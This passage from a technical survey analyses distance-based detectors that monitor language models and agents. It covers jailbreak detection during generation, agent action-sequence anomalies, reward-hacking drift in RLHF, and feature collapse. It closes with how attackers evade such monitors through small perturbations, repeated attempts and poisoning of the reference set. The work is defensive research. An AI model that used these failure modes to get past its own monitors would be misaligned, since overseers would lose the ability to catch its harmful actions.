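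OpenAI's misalignment monitor is closer in purpose to MOOD. It reads the conversation and the agent's private reasoning and actions, checking for actions the user did not authorise, such as transferring sensitive data. It works while the agent runs and can pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem, though OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

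Developers also use responses between blocking and logging. The system card for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, describes an option for users to retry a flagged prompt on a less capable model, which OpenAI presents as a way to reduce friction for harmless users. When the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect cyber use, the system falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. After a false alarm, the user then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none. This could make a detector with low precision more tolerable, but it works only when the danger comes from the model's capabilities. A weaker model may be just as likely to lie about a failed tool call, for example.

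Google DeepMind uses probes like those of Kramár and colleagues with Gemini. The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which is a failure on unfamiliar data. They then redesigned the probes, trained them on more varied data and added the language model for uncertain cases. Distance from a reference set is still used in research systems such as *AdaptiveGuard*.

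The lack of a published example is only weak evidence that nobody uses these scores. OpenAI says its account summarizes an internal report that contains details attackers could use. Developers also have no settled standard for what to monitor or disclose. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems as nascent.

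## Comparing token streams, action sequences and trained policies

Most of the detectors discussed so far compare one embedding with a reference set. To assess behaviour over time, a detector has to combine a series of embeddings, one for each token, action or sampled response. Averaging them can hide one bad step, the order of the steps can matter, and the detector may have to decide before the sequence ends.

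### Averages, maxima and windows

Suppose a detector scores each of an agent's 100 steps. Ordinary steps score 1, and a step that emails a user's data to a stranger scores 10. The table compares three ways of combining the scores. The third takes the highest average over any ten consecutive steps.

| Sequence | Mean | Maximum | Highest ten-step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary steps | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |
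| One step at 10, 99 at 1 | 1.09 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Ten steps in a row at 4, 90 at 1 | 1.30 | 4 | 4.0 |

The email barely changes the mean but is easy to detect with the maximum. The ten-step window is better for detecting a long run of moderately odd steps. However, the maximum also produces more false alarms as sequences get longer, because each extra step is another chance to cross the threshold.

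No single method works best in all experiments with probes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum over tokens did worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons, and lowered AUROC on truthfulness by up to 0.10. However, the researchers had fitted their probes only to last tokens, which put the maximum at a disadvantage. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum for social and governance content.

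A network can also learn how much weight to give each token. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), learned weights did worse than a plain average, especially on long responses. One suggested reason is that unsafe examples are rare, so the network gets little training signal about which tokens matter. For long prompts, Kramár and colleagues replaced such weights with the score of the single highest-scoring token, or the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens, so that the rest of the prompt would not dilute a short harmful passage.

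All of these methods lose the order of steps if the detector embeds each step separately and then takes the mean or maximum. An agent that asks for permission and then deletes a folder gets the same score as one that deletes the folder and then asks. Using activations partly avoids this problem because each token's activations depend on the text before it.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

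*TrajGuard* monitors a model's activations during generation and can stop a harmful reply partway through. Its premise is that a jailbreak prompt can look harmless, but the activations move towards those of harmful requests once the model starts answering.

The researchers chose 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions as reference data, so the detector scores outputs against two sets of stored prompts. They left out harmful replies because models often refuse malicious requests, which makes such replies hard to collect.

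At each token, the detector averages the activations of the last three tokens and reduces them to 64 dimensions. It then subtracts the Mahalanobis distance to the malicious mean from the distance to the benign mean. A positive result means that the text is closer to the malicious instructions. The detector smooths this difference over eight tokens, discarding extreme values, and averages it over eight layers to get r. The running score p is

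pₜ = 0.8 pₜ₋₁ + 0.2 rₜ

If r jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, p rises to 2.0, 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9 over the next four tokens. An alarm requires three consecutive scores at or above the threshold, so a threshold of 5 triggers it at the sixth token. If r returns to 0 after one token, p never exceeds 2. The design is therefore suited to detecting jailbreaks that produce a long harmful passage, but it could miss a single wrong dose in an otherwise safe answer.

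An alarm pauses the reply, and the same language model reads the prompt and the partial reply to judge whether the text is safe. If it is, p returns to zero and generation continues.

The test used 12 known jailbreak methods on 100 harmful requests. The attacks were artificial, but the models wrote the harmful replies themselves. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the 12 methods. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, read only the prompts in this test.

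| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

TrajGuard's reported defence rate of 95% is 100% minus the average attack success rate in the last column. This overstates the detector's contribution, because about 35% of the attacks failed without any defence. TrajGuard reduced the number of successful attacks by about 92%. Qwen3Guard did nearly as well by reading only the prompts, but the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done on the replies.

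The paper reports an average success rate of 0.05% in a further test on Qwen3-32B. This must mean 5%, because its table lists 0.01 for one attack method, and the lowest nonzero rate for 100 requests is 1%.

The reported false positive rate of 1.5% is also easy to misread, because it is an increase over the undefended model's rate. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Vicuna had a rate of 37% with no defence, presumably because it refused many of the questions itself. TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points there and none on ordinary instructions. The increase was small mainly because of the second check. Without it, the distance score raised the false positive rate by about 18 points, though the researchers had set the threshold for a rate of at most 0.5%. The gap may arise partly because every reply gives the detector many chances to raise an alarm, and partly because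 XSTest questions resemble malicious ones.

Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. On Vicuna, raising the alarm after one high score let 2% of attacks succeed and added 8.9 percentage points to the false positive rate. Requiring five high scores in a row let 10% succeed and added 0.8 points.

The reported delay of 5.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard, includes only the extra computing time. The system typically detected an attack after 18 to 33 tokens, but took an average of 86 for one elaborate role-play method. A service that shows each word as the model writes it would have shown the user that much of the reply before the system detected the attack.

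### Comparing an agent's actions with its task

An agent's actions can be individually reasonable but wrong for the task. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains an encoder to detect this. The reference set is 5,752 normal action sequences from two public collections, one of customer-service plans and one of harmless tool calls. The collections' creators decided what counted as normal.

The system is a Siamese network, which trains two encoders to produce comparable embeddings. One encoder turns the task description into 128 numbers. The other, a recurrent network, reads the actions in order and compresses them into 128 numbers as well. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the actions from that embedding. The training loss is

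L = L_triplet + 0.5 · L_reconstruction

The triplet loss uses the task description as the anchor, the matching action sequence as the positive and other sequences in the batch as negatives. A sequence that fits another task should therefore lie far from the description. The reconstruction loss trains the network on the usual order of actions, so a badly ordered sequence should be hard to reconstruct.

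GPT-5 created the main test anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal sequences. In one example, an agent handling a phone contract also searches for new apps to download. The search is out of place but hardly dangerous, so the test mostly measures whether the detector flags unfamiliar actions.

Advani reports F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The full system scored 0.92, compared with 0.82 when trained with the triplet loss alone and 0.75 with reconstruction alone. Its precision and recall imply that it also flagged roughly 5% of normal sequences.

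Three standard anomaly detectors that received only the average embedding of the steps scored 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. Flagging every sequence would score about 0.63. Advani blames averaging for hiding the inserted steps, but this may not be the main cause. The example sequences are short, so one unusual step can still shift the average noticeably. For example, if one of five steps scores 10 instead of 1, the mean rises from 1 to 2.8. The detectors also were not given the task, and without it, searching for apps does not look obviously wrong.

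The external tests used failures that were less artificial. The system caught 86% of 3,802 sequences from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal sequences, so these tests measure recall but not the false positive rate. The system's F1 fell from 0.96 on sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten, because it has to compress each sequence into 128 numbers. It took 32 milliseconds per sequence, while the language models that Advani tested as judges took at least 557. The best judge had a slightly higher F1 of 0.95.

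### Natural failures and the value of order

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, use failures that arose without being deliberately inserted. They first screened each task with ten attempts and discarded any task on which all ten succeeded or all ten failed. Three language models then attempted each remaining task 50 times. The tasks covered customer service, function calls and medical diagnosis, and the researchers used each benchmark's own scoring to identify failed attempts. These were failures to complete a task, which need not be unsafe.

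Their encoder, Precog-RM, takes ready-made embeddings of every action and every response from the environment, processes them with a small transformer and averages the results into one vector z. For each new task, it averages the vectors of a few labelled successes into one prototype and those of a few failures into another. The predicted chance of success is

P(success) = exp(−d(z, c₊)) / [ exp(−d(z, c₊)) + exp(−d(z, c₋)) ]

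Here c₊ is the success prototype and c₋ is the failure prototype. An attempt at a distance of 1 from c₊ and 2 from c₋ has a predicted 73% chance of success. The researchers train the encoder on many tasks so that this calculation works on new tasks without further training.

With about 33 labelled attempts per task, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 across nine combinations of benchmark and model. A much simpler method, which averages the original embeddings and compares the result with the average success and the average failure, reached 0.74 to 0.90. Averaging therefore doesn't always destroy the signal, at least when the detector has examples of both success and failure on the same task.

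Gill and colleagues grouped similar steps into states and trained classifiers on either single states or short sequences of them. Order mattered less than one might expect, as sequences clearly helped in only one of the nine combinations, where they raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.948. Precog-RM, which ignores order, scored 0.873 on that combination. Order may matter more for a safety monitor than it did in these tasks, because asking for permission is useful only before the agent acts.

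Precog-RM can also score an unfinished attempt, and one version abstains when its prediction is uncertain. The researchers used it during reinforcement learning to stop attempts whose outcome already seemed clear. This saved up to 47.3% of the training computation on retail tasks and left the success rate within one standard deviation of normal training. A wrong prediction does more harm in deployment, where it could interrupt a user's task or let a harmful action through. The method also needs labelled successes and failures of the same task, which a developer won't have for a new request.

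Instead of measuring distances, a developer can train a verifier on labelled steps. The verifier in *TrajAD* (2026) checks each action together with its result and can halt the agent before the next action.

### Detecting drift during reinforcement learning

A detector can also compare a model with its own earlier version. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses of the model being trained, called the policy. The policy may learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, for example by padding its answers if longer ones score higher. Developers usually penalise the policy for changing its token probabilities too much. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with only a small change in those probabilities.

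In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure the change in the reward model's embeddings instead. Their reference set is the starting model's responses from before reinforcement learning. They chose the model and the prompts but did not select the responses for quality, so any fault the starting model already has counts as normal.

Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from them. Its training loss is

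L = −log σ( r(x⁺) − r(x⁻) ) + β · KL

Here x⁺ is the response people preferred, x⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ turns the difference in reward into a probability. The KL term pulls the embeddings of both responses towards a standard Gaussian, which penalizes storing information that doesn't help predict preferences. The weight β sets how strongly the network compresses.

The first version, *InfoRM* (2024), grouped the policy's responses into clusters. It multiplied each cluster's size by the distance from its centre to the starting model's nearest response and summed the results. The later version uses Mahalanobis distance and flags responses that would be rarer than 1 in 100 under a Gaussian fitted to the starting model's responses. With 128 dimensions, the cutoff is a squared distance of about 168, compared with an average of 128. The share of flagged responses measures how far the policy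 has drifted.

The share of flagged responses can be informative even when individual flags are not. If the Gaussian fits, about 10 of 1,000 responses should exceed the limit by chance. If 50 do, the policy has almost certainly changed, though a reviewer can't tell from the distance alone which flags are accidental. In practice the 1% rate is only nominal, because the researchers first remove extreme responses from the reference set, which reduces its spread.

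The exploitative responses arose naturally in training, and GPT-4 labelled them based on heavy repetition, excessive caution and answers that strayed from the question. These faults make a response worse but seldom dangerous. In plots covering 15 datasets and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the exploitative responses lay much farther from the reference set than the policy's normal responses. The plots support a link between distance and exploitation, but don't give the recall at a fixed false positive rate.

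The result depended on both the encoder and the distance. In the embeddings of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably match the exploitative responses. With InfoRM's embeddings, the groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was near zero for nearly all responses.

With an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used this rise as a signal to stop training, and the resulting Llama 2 7B model did better in GPT-4's comparisons than one trained to the end. They also tried subtracting a multiple of the distance from the reward, so that the policy would avoid outliers. On prompts that tested harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 7B trained with this penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and the version without it in 16.3%, with ties in the rest. On general instructions, the two figures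 were close, at 28.6% and 27.6%.

The penalty trains the policy to keep the distance small, which makes the distance less useful as an independent check. A low share of outliers partly results from this training, and the policy could still exploit the reward model in ways that these embeddings don't capture. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence that the responses improved, though GPT-4 also labelled the exploitative responses.

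## Why the distance misleads when the data change

A distance reflects only the differences that the encoder preserves, weighted by the distance formula. The detector therefore misses changes in new data that the encoder discards, and raises false alarms when the encoder emphasises harmless ones. For example, exploitative responses stood out in InfoRM's embeddings but not reliably in those of an ordinary reward model, although both networks received the same text.

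### Features the encoder discards

Suppose every input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder outputs only x₁. The reference set holds inputs with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ equal to 0. The new input (0.3, 100) is unlike anything in the reference set, but it has the same embedding, 0.3, as the familiar input (0.3, 0). The distance between their embeddings is therefore zero under any distance formula.

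Training on labels favours encoders like this one. If the label depends only on x₁, a classifier has no use for x₂. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this for a network that minimises

L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

Here x is the input, z is the embedding and y is the label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalizes information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. The proof divides the input into features that determine its class and features that determine its domain, such as whether it is an X-ray, and assumes the two sets are independent. If all training images come from one domain, the best embedding that still determines the label contains no information about the domain.

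Real training only approaches this ideal. Suppose z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The weight w₂ has no effect on the predictions, so fitting the examples doesn't change its random starting value. Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, moves it towards zero. A network can therefore stay sensitive to x₂ by accident, which is one reason to expect partial failures in practice.

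Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the classifier to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

Embeddings of unfamiliar inputs can land on top of those of familiar ones, a problem that *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) calls feature collapse. To check for it, the paper plots two histograms, one for familiar inputs and one for unfamiliar inputs, showing how densely the familiar data surround each embedding. Collapse would make the histograms overlap, so histograms that don't overlap rule it out. Overlap alone doesn't prove collapse, since two different points can lie in equally dense regions.

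In a more direct test, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, then evaluate it on new examples of each. If this classifier can't separate the two groups, a distance measured on the same embeddings is unlikely to do so. Even with the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might find a difference that a linear one misses.

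### Useful features with too little weight

If the linear classifier succeeds where the distance fails, the embedding contains the necessary information, but the distance formula gives it too little weight. In tests on four ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful principal components. They chose how many to keep by looking at the unfamiliar images, which a developer can't do in advance. With one of the networks, keeping the 32 components that helped to detect one set of unfamiliar images also made two other sets harder to detect.

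A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why a better description of familiar data can make a worse detector. The familiar data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unfamiliar data have mean 2 and the same variance. Measuring distance from the true mean gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking inputs by value, with larger ones counted as less familiar, gives 0.921. The distance does worse because it also treats familiar inputs far below zero as unfamiliar. But a developer would only choose to rank by value if they already knew that the unfamiliar data lay above the familiar data.

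Adding the classifier's confidence to the distance doesn't reliably solve either problem. Li and colleagues summed normalised versions of the two scores, which helped some models detect unfamiliar textures but had no clear advantage on two other sets. Both scores come from the same network, so a feature that the network discards is missing from both. Feng and colleagues' combined monitor has the same limitation, because its guard logit and Mahalanobis distance both depend on the guard model's activations.

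### Confounds in the test data

A detector can also do well in a test by measuring a confound, which is a property that differs between the safe and unsafe test sets but isn't what makes an output unsafe. Common examples are topic, writing style, length and language. In Saghir's test on spam, the AUROC fell almost to chance once the lengths matched, which shows how much of a result a single confound can explain.

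Format is a confound in the evaluation of *AdaptiveGuard*, which scores prompts rather than outputs. The unfamiliar test set contains 1,050 harmful requests rewritten with ten jailbreak methods, such as encoding them in Base64, translating them into Zulu or wrapping them in a role-play template. The familiar set contains 954 requests in ordinary language, 640 of them harmful. The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which implies about 33 false alarms on the familiar set. A detector could achieve this by recognising ciphers and templates, without representing harm.

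A developer could expose the problem by comparing the distances for a harmless request, a harmful request, and Base64 versions of both. The table gives invented distances for these four versions.

| | Plain English | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Harmful request | 3.2 | 9.1 |

Almost all of the difference between the encoded harmful request and the plain ones comes from the encoding, as the encoded harmless request shows. Without that harmless request for comparison, the detector would look excellent, since 9.1 is far above 3.0 and 3.2. The evaluation of *AdaptiveGuard* includes no harmless requests in the jailbreak formats, so it can't show whether its detector also responds mainly to the format rather than the harm.

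To test a detector on outputs, the developer can make pairs of replies that differ only in the part that makes one of them unsafe. A correct medical answer and a copy with ten times the dose have the same topic and style and nearly the same length. So do a true and a false report of the same tool call. If the detector scores the unsafe reply higher in only about half the pairs, its performance on unmatched data probably comes from a confound.

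A detector that fails this test may still be useful. For example, a restaurant-booking assistant should rarely receive Base64, so the format alone may justify a second check. But the developer should then describe the detector as recognising unusual formats, and shouldn't expect it to catch harmful requests in plain language.

### Similar words with opposite meanings

Some unsafe outputs differ from safe ones by a single word. Suppose, for example, that a detector uses cosine distance with an encoder that only counts words, and its reference set contains the warning "Never mix bleach with ammonia".

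| New output | Words shared with the warning | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mix bleach with ammonia | 4 | 0.11 |
| Keep bleach away from ammonia | 2 | 0.60 |

The dangerous instruction is much closer to the warning than the safe paraphrase is, so any threshold that flags the instruction also flags the paraphrase. Ignoring word order causes a similar problem. "The user approved what the agent sent" and "The agent approved what the user sent" contain the same words, so the distance between them is zero, although only the first describes human approval.

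Modern encoders process words in context and can represent both differences, but their training determines how far apart they place the two meanings. An encoder trained mainly for search may place the warning and the instruction close together because both are relevant to the same question.

A developer can check an encoder before building a detector on it. For each of several hundred safe outputs, they can write one paraphrase and one version that reverses the meaning with as few changes as possible, then measure how often the paraphrase is closer to the original than the reversal is. Swapped roles, altered numbers and removed conditions need their own examples, since an encoder that handles "not" well may still confuse 5 mg with 50 mg.

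### What fine-tuning gains and loses

A pretrained encoder is trained on many kinds of data, so it tends to place different kinds far apart. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can remove this separation because the task doesn't require it. Yang and colleagues measured this effect using image datasets that each cover one domain, such as pathology slides, satellite photographs or playing cards. They held out a third of each dataset's classes as unfamiliar images from the same domain, and used other collections, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, as unfamiliar domains.

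The table gives FPR@95 for nearest-neighbour distance, averaged over ten datasets. The encoder is DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images.

| Encoder | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the dataset | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | 65.2% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning helped the detector recognise new classes within a domain, though it still did so poorly. It also made the detector much worse at recognising images from other domains, which should be easier. A network trained from scratch with the supervised contrastive loss was also weak on other domains, with an FPR@95 of 32.9%.

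The last row uses two detectors in sequence. The first measures an image's distance to its 50th-nearest training image in the pretrained embeddings and flags the image if that distance is beyond the range that covers 99% of the training images. Images it doesn't flag go to the second detector, which uses the fine-tuned embeddings. This recovers most of the pretrained encoder's ability to recognise other domains and loses little on new classes.

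These results only partly support the theory. Even after fine-tuning, the detector detected other domains better than new classes, so the network had not discarded all information about the domain. The abstract also overstates one failure, reporting an FPR@95 of 53% for detecting handwritten digits with a network trained on medical images. In the detailed results for pathology slides, 53.0% is the average over eight unfamiliar collections, and the figure for digits is 38.2%.

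The evidence for text is thinner but suggests a similar trade-off. Feng and colleagues got better results from the activations of a fine-tuned guard model than from those of the original pretrained model. Most of their test conversations were in English and came from an assistant, so they resemble new classes in a familiar domain more than images from a different domain. A developer who expects both kinds of change could run the general-purpose encoder alongside the fine-tuned one, which requires a second set of embeddings and another threshold.

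### Different layers detect different changes

Fine-tuning doesn't affect every layer equally, so the choice of layer can determine whether a detector detects a change. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, tested the effect of layer choice on chest X-rays. They trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs using scans with no medical devices, then measured Mahalanobis distance after each operation in the network. In one test, the unfamiliar scans contained pacemakers. In the other, they trained only on men's scans and tested on women's. The table gives the AUROC for two common image networks.

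| Unfamiliar scans | Network | Last hidden layer | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet18 | 0.571 | 0.751 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.558 | 0.764 |
| Women | ResNet18 | 0.556 | 0.722 |
| Women | VGG16 | 0.552 | 0.763 |

The last hidden layer, which many studies use, performed close to chance in all four cases. It feeds the final decision, so it may have lost details that don't help with the diagnosis. The best layer also depended on the type of change. When the researchers added artificial marks to X-rays, grey squares and white rings were easiest to detect in different layers. Weights that combined the layers well for one mark made the other harder to detect.

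The figures for the best position are upper limits, because finding that position required the unfamiliar scans. A simple sum over all layers except the last reached 0.714 for pacemakers with ResNet18 without this search. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that an average over all layers is a sensible default for text.

Anthony and Kamnitsas propose running four detectors at different depths and flagging an image if any of them does. With ResNet18, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of familiar scans accepted) of 71.4% when the system had to detect both pacemakers and women's scans. The best weighted sum of layers reached 68.1%. But Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned the four thresholds on the same two types of change, and each extra detector can add false alarms.

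A network may diagnose an image correctly even when a detector flags it as unfamiliar, as when a network trained on men's scans reads a woman's scan. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that detectors based on a network's features are better than its confidence at recognising unfamiliar images, but worse at predicting its mistakes. Using these detectors to reject images can therefore lower accuracy on the images that remain, much as Darrin and colleagues found with translations.

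### What theory rules out

Better encoders and layers can reduce these failures, but no detector trained only on familiar data can handle every possible change. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine what such a detector can learn. The algorithm is trained only on independent, labelled examples of familiar data, then used on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error any available rule could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

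If every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is possible, detection is not learnable with any useful set of rules, mainly because the two can overlap. Suppose familiar embeddings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.8 to 1.8, so that a fifth of each lies between 0.8 and 1. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts everything in the overlap and is wrong on 2% of inputs, while flagging the overlap would be wrong on 18%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the error rates are reversed and flagging is better. The familiar examples are identical in both cases, so the algorithm can't learn from them which rule to use.

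Removing the overlap isn't always enough. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable under three conditions:

- For every possible input, at least one available rule would flag it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a rule can accept.
- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many labelling patterns it can fit. This holds for many ordinary neural networks.

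Intuitively, a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and unfamiliar data might lie in them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later proves similar limits for AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of setting a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection becomes possible if familiar and unfamiliar data are always more than a known distance τ apart. The paper's general procedure then amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, which accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a stored example. This detector never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows.

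It may be impossible to say in advance how many examples this takes. If the familiar data lie within a region of limited size, a fixed number is enough, but that number can be enormous. Dividing each side of a square into ten parts gives 100 cells, while doing the same to a ten-dimensional cube gives 10 billion, and the examples may have to cover most of the cells.

For a safety monitor, the required gap must exist between embeddings, not just between texts. These theorems describe worst cases, so they don't predict how well a particular detector will work on a given dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are more favourable than the worst case. A developer therefore needs evidence about the changes their own system is likely to meet.

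### Learning from flagged prompts

Since no fixed detector covers every change, a developer can update the system as new data arrive. *AdaptiveGuard* does this for jailbreak prompts. Its guard model is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts of under 100 characters. Training also uses 17,176 known jailbreaks to separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones through an additional loss:

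L = max(0, E(x) − m₁)² + max(0, m₂ − E(x′))²

The energy E is a score computed from the guard model's outputs, and it should be low for familiar prompts. The loss pushes E below m₁ for an ordinary prompt x and above m₂ for a known jailbreak x′.

The system flags a prompt if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. It then updates the guard model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Of three thresholds, this one performed best on the test data. It falsely flagged about 3.5% of the familiar test prompts, although only 1% of the training prompts exceeded it.

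The researchers tested the updates with the jailbreaks that the detector had caught. For each of the ten methods, they fed the guard model about 50 prompts one at a time and measured its recall on 50 others. The guard model reached its best recall after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a larger guard model given the same updates. Its F1 on familiar prompts was still about 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard. Retraining all of the guard model's parameters instead of using LoRA lowered the F1 to 80%, so the smaller update preserved more of the model's performance on familiar prompts.

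This fast learning may occur because every prompt in a group uses the same template or code, which lets the guard model raise its recall by learning that the format is unsafe. After 50 harmful requests in Zulu, it might block every request in Zulu. The test of familiar prompts wouldn't reveal this because those prompts are all in ordinary language.

Training on some kinds of unfamiliar data may also do little to help a model recognise other kinds. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Similarly, training on ten jailbreak methods may help a model detect an eleventh only if it resembles the others.

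The test also left out the hardest part of updating, which is deciding how to label flagged prompts for the guard model. Every prompt used for an update was a jailbreak, so "unsafe" was always the right label. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1% are jailbreaks, and the detector performs as it did in the test. It would flag about 955 jailbreaks and 35,000 ordinary prompts. Someone has to review these prompts before the system updates on them, because if it labelled them all unsafe, about 97% of its updates would come from prompts that aren't jailbreaks.

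Each update also changes the guard model's activations, so the developer has to recompute the means and covariance from the original training prompts. The jailbreaks in the published test were chosen before any updates, so the test doesn't show how well the detector works afterwards.

### Adding examples to the safe reference set

A developer can also leave the encoder unchanged and add harmless examples to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did to reduce false alarms on Swahili. This takes fewer resources than retraining and is easy to reverse. But if a reviewer mistakes an unsafe output for a safe one and adds it to the set, the detector will treat similar outputs as familiar.

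A few such mistakes may be enough. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor with both scores flagged 457 unsafe conversations. Suppose reviewers wrongly clear 5% of these and add every conversation they judge safe to the reference set. About 23 unsafe conversations then enter the set, slightly more than the 20 examples that made Feng and colleagues' detector accept most Swahili conversations. If all 23 are of one kind, the detector may start to accept that kind. Reviewers would then see fewer such cases, making the mistake harder to discover.

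Correctly labelled additions can also cause problems if they are extreme. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that extreme training examples can lie closer to slightly unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, the opposite of what the detector assumes. Unusual examples can also raise the threshold. Yang and colleagues often needed a threshold of about 1.78 to accept 99% of the training images in a dataset of rock photographs whose outliers include a marble countertop, compared with 0.47 for pathology slides. Lowering the target to 98% cut the FPR@95 on other domains from 52.5% to 27.9%.

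Developers can limit the damage by holding new examples in a separate set until a second reviewer has checked them. Before merging the sets, they can measure recall on a fixed collection of unsafe outputs and reject the additions if recall falls. If they record the source of each example, they can also remove a bad batch later. The recall check can't detect a loss of recall on failures that nobody has identified, because the fixed collection contains only known failures.

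## How far the detectors withstand deliberate manipulation

An attacker deliberately looks for the unsafe outputs that the detector scores lowest, so average recall is a poor guide to how well the detector will do against one. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unsafe replies in a test. Someone who tries 50 versions of a request, each with an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful reply past the detector, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

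### What an attacker wants, knows and can change

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) defines two attacks on a detector that flags an input x when its score g(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In the first, the attacker adds a small change δ to an unfamiliar input so that g(x + δ) ≤ τ and the input passes. In a safety monitor, this can let a harmful output through. In the second, the attacker changes a familiar input so that g(x + δ) > τ and the detector flags it. These false alarms could interrupt another user's work or fill the review queue.

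Some attackers may know the encoder, the reference set, the distance formula and the threshold, while others see only whether the system answers. Keeping the detector secret helps less when it uses public components. For example, Ganguly and colleagues use three ready-made sentence encoders, which an attacker could also obtain.

Attackers differ in what they can change. Someone who attacks an image detector can alter the pixels it scores. A chatbot user writes only the prompt, and so influences the scored reply indirectly. An agent also reads web pages and tool results, which a third party may have written. Someone who can add examples to the reference set could deliberately do the same harm as mistaken additions. People who run an open model on their own computers can alter its activations directly, but they could also switch the detector off.

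### Why distance gives no automatic protection

A small change to an input need not produce a small change in its embedding. An encoder f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · |x′ − x|

This means that the embedding never moves more than L times as far as the input does. Let the score s be the Euclidean distance from the embedding to the centroid. When a point moves, its distance to any fixed point changes by at most the length of the move, so an input change of size e gives

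|s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · e

The same limit holds for nearest-neighbour distance. The distance to each stored example changes by at most L · e, so the k-th smallest distance also changes by at most L · e.

Suppose an unsafe output scores 0.3 above the threshold and L is 2. To reverse the decision, the attacker has to lower the score by 0.3, which takes a change of at least 0.3/2 = 0.15.

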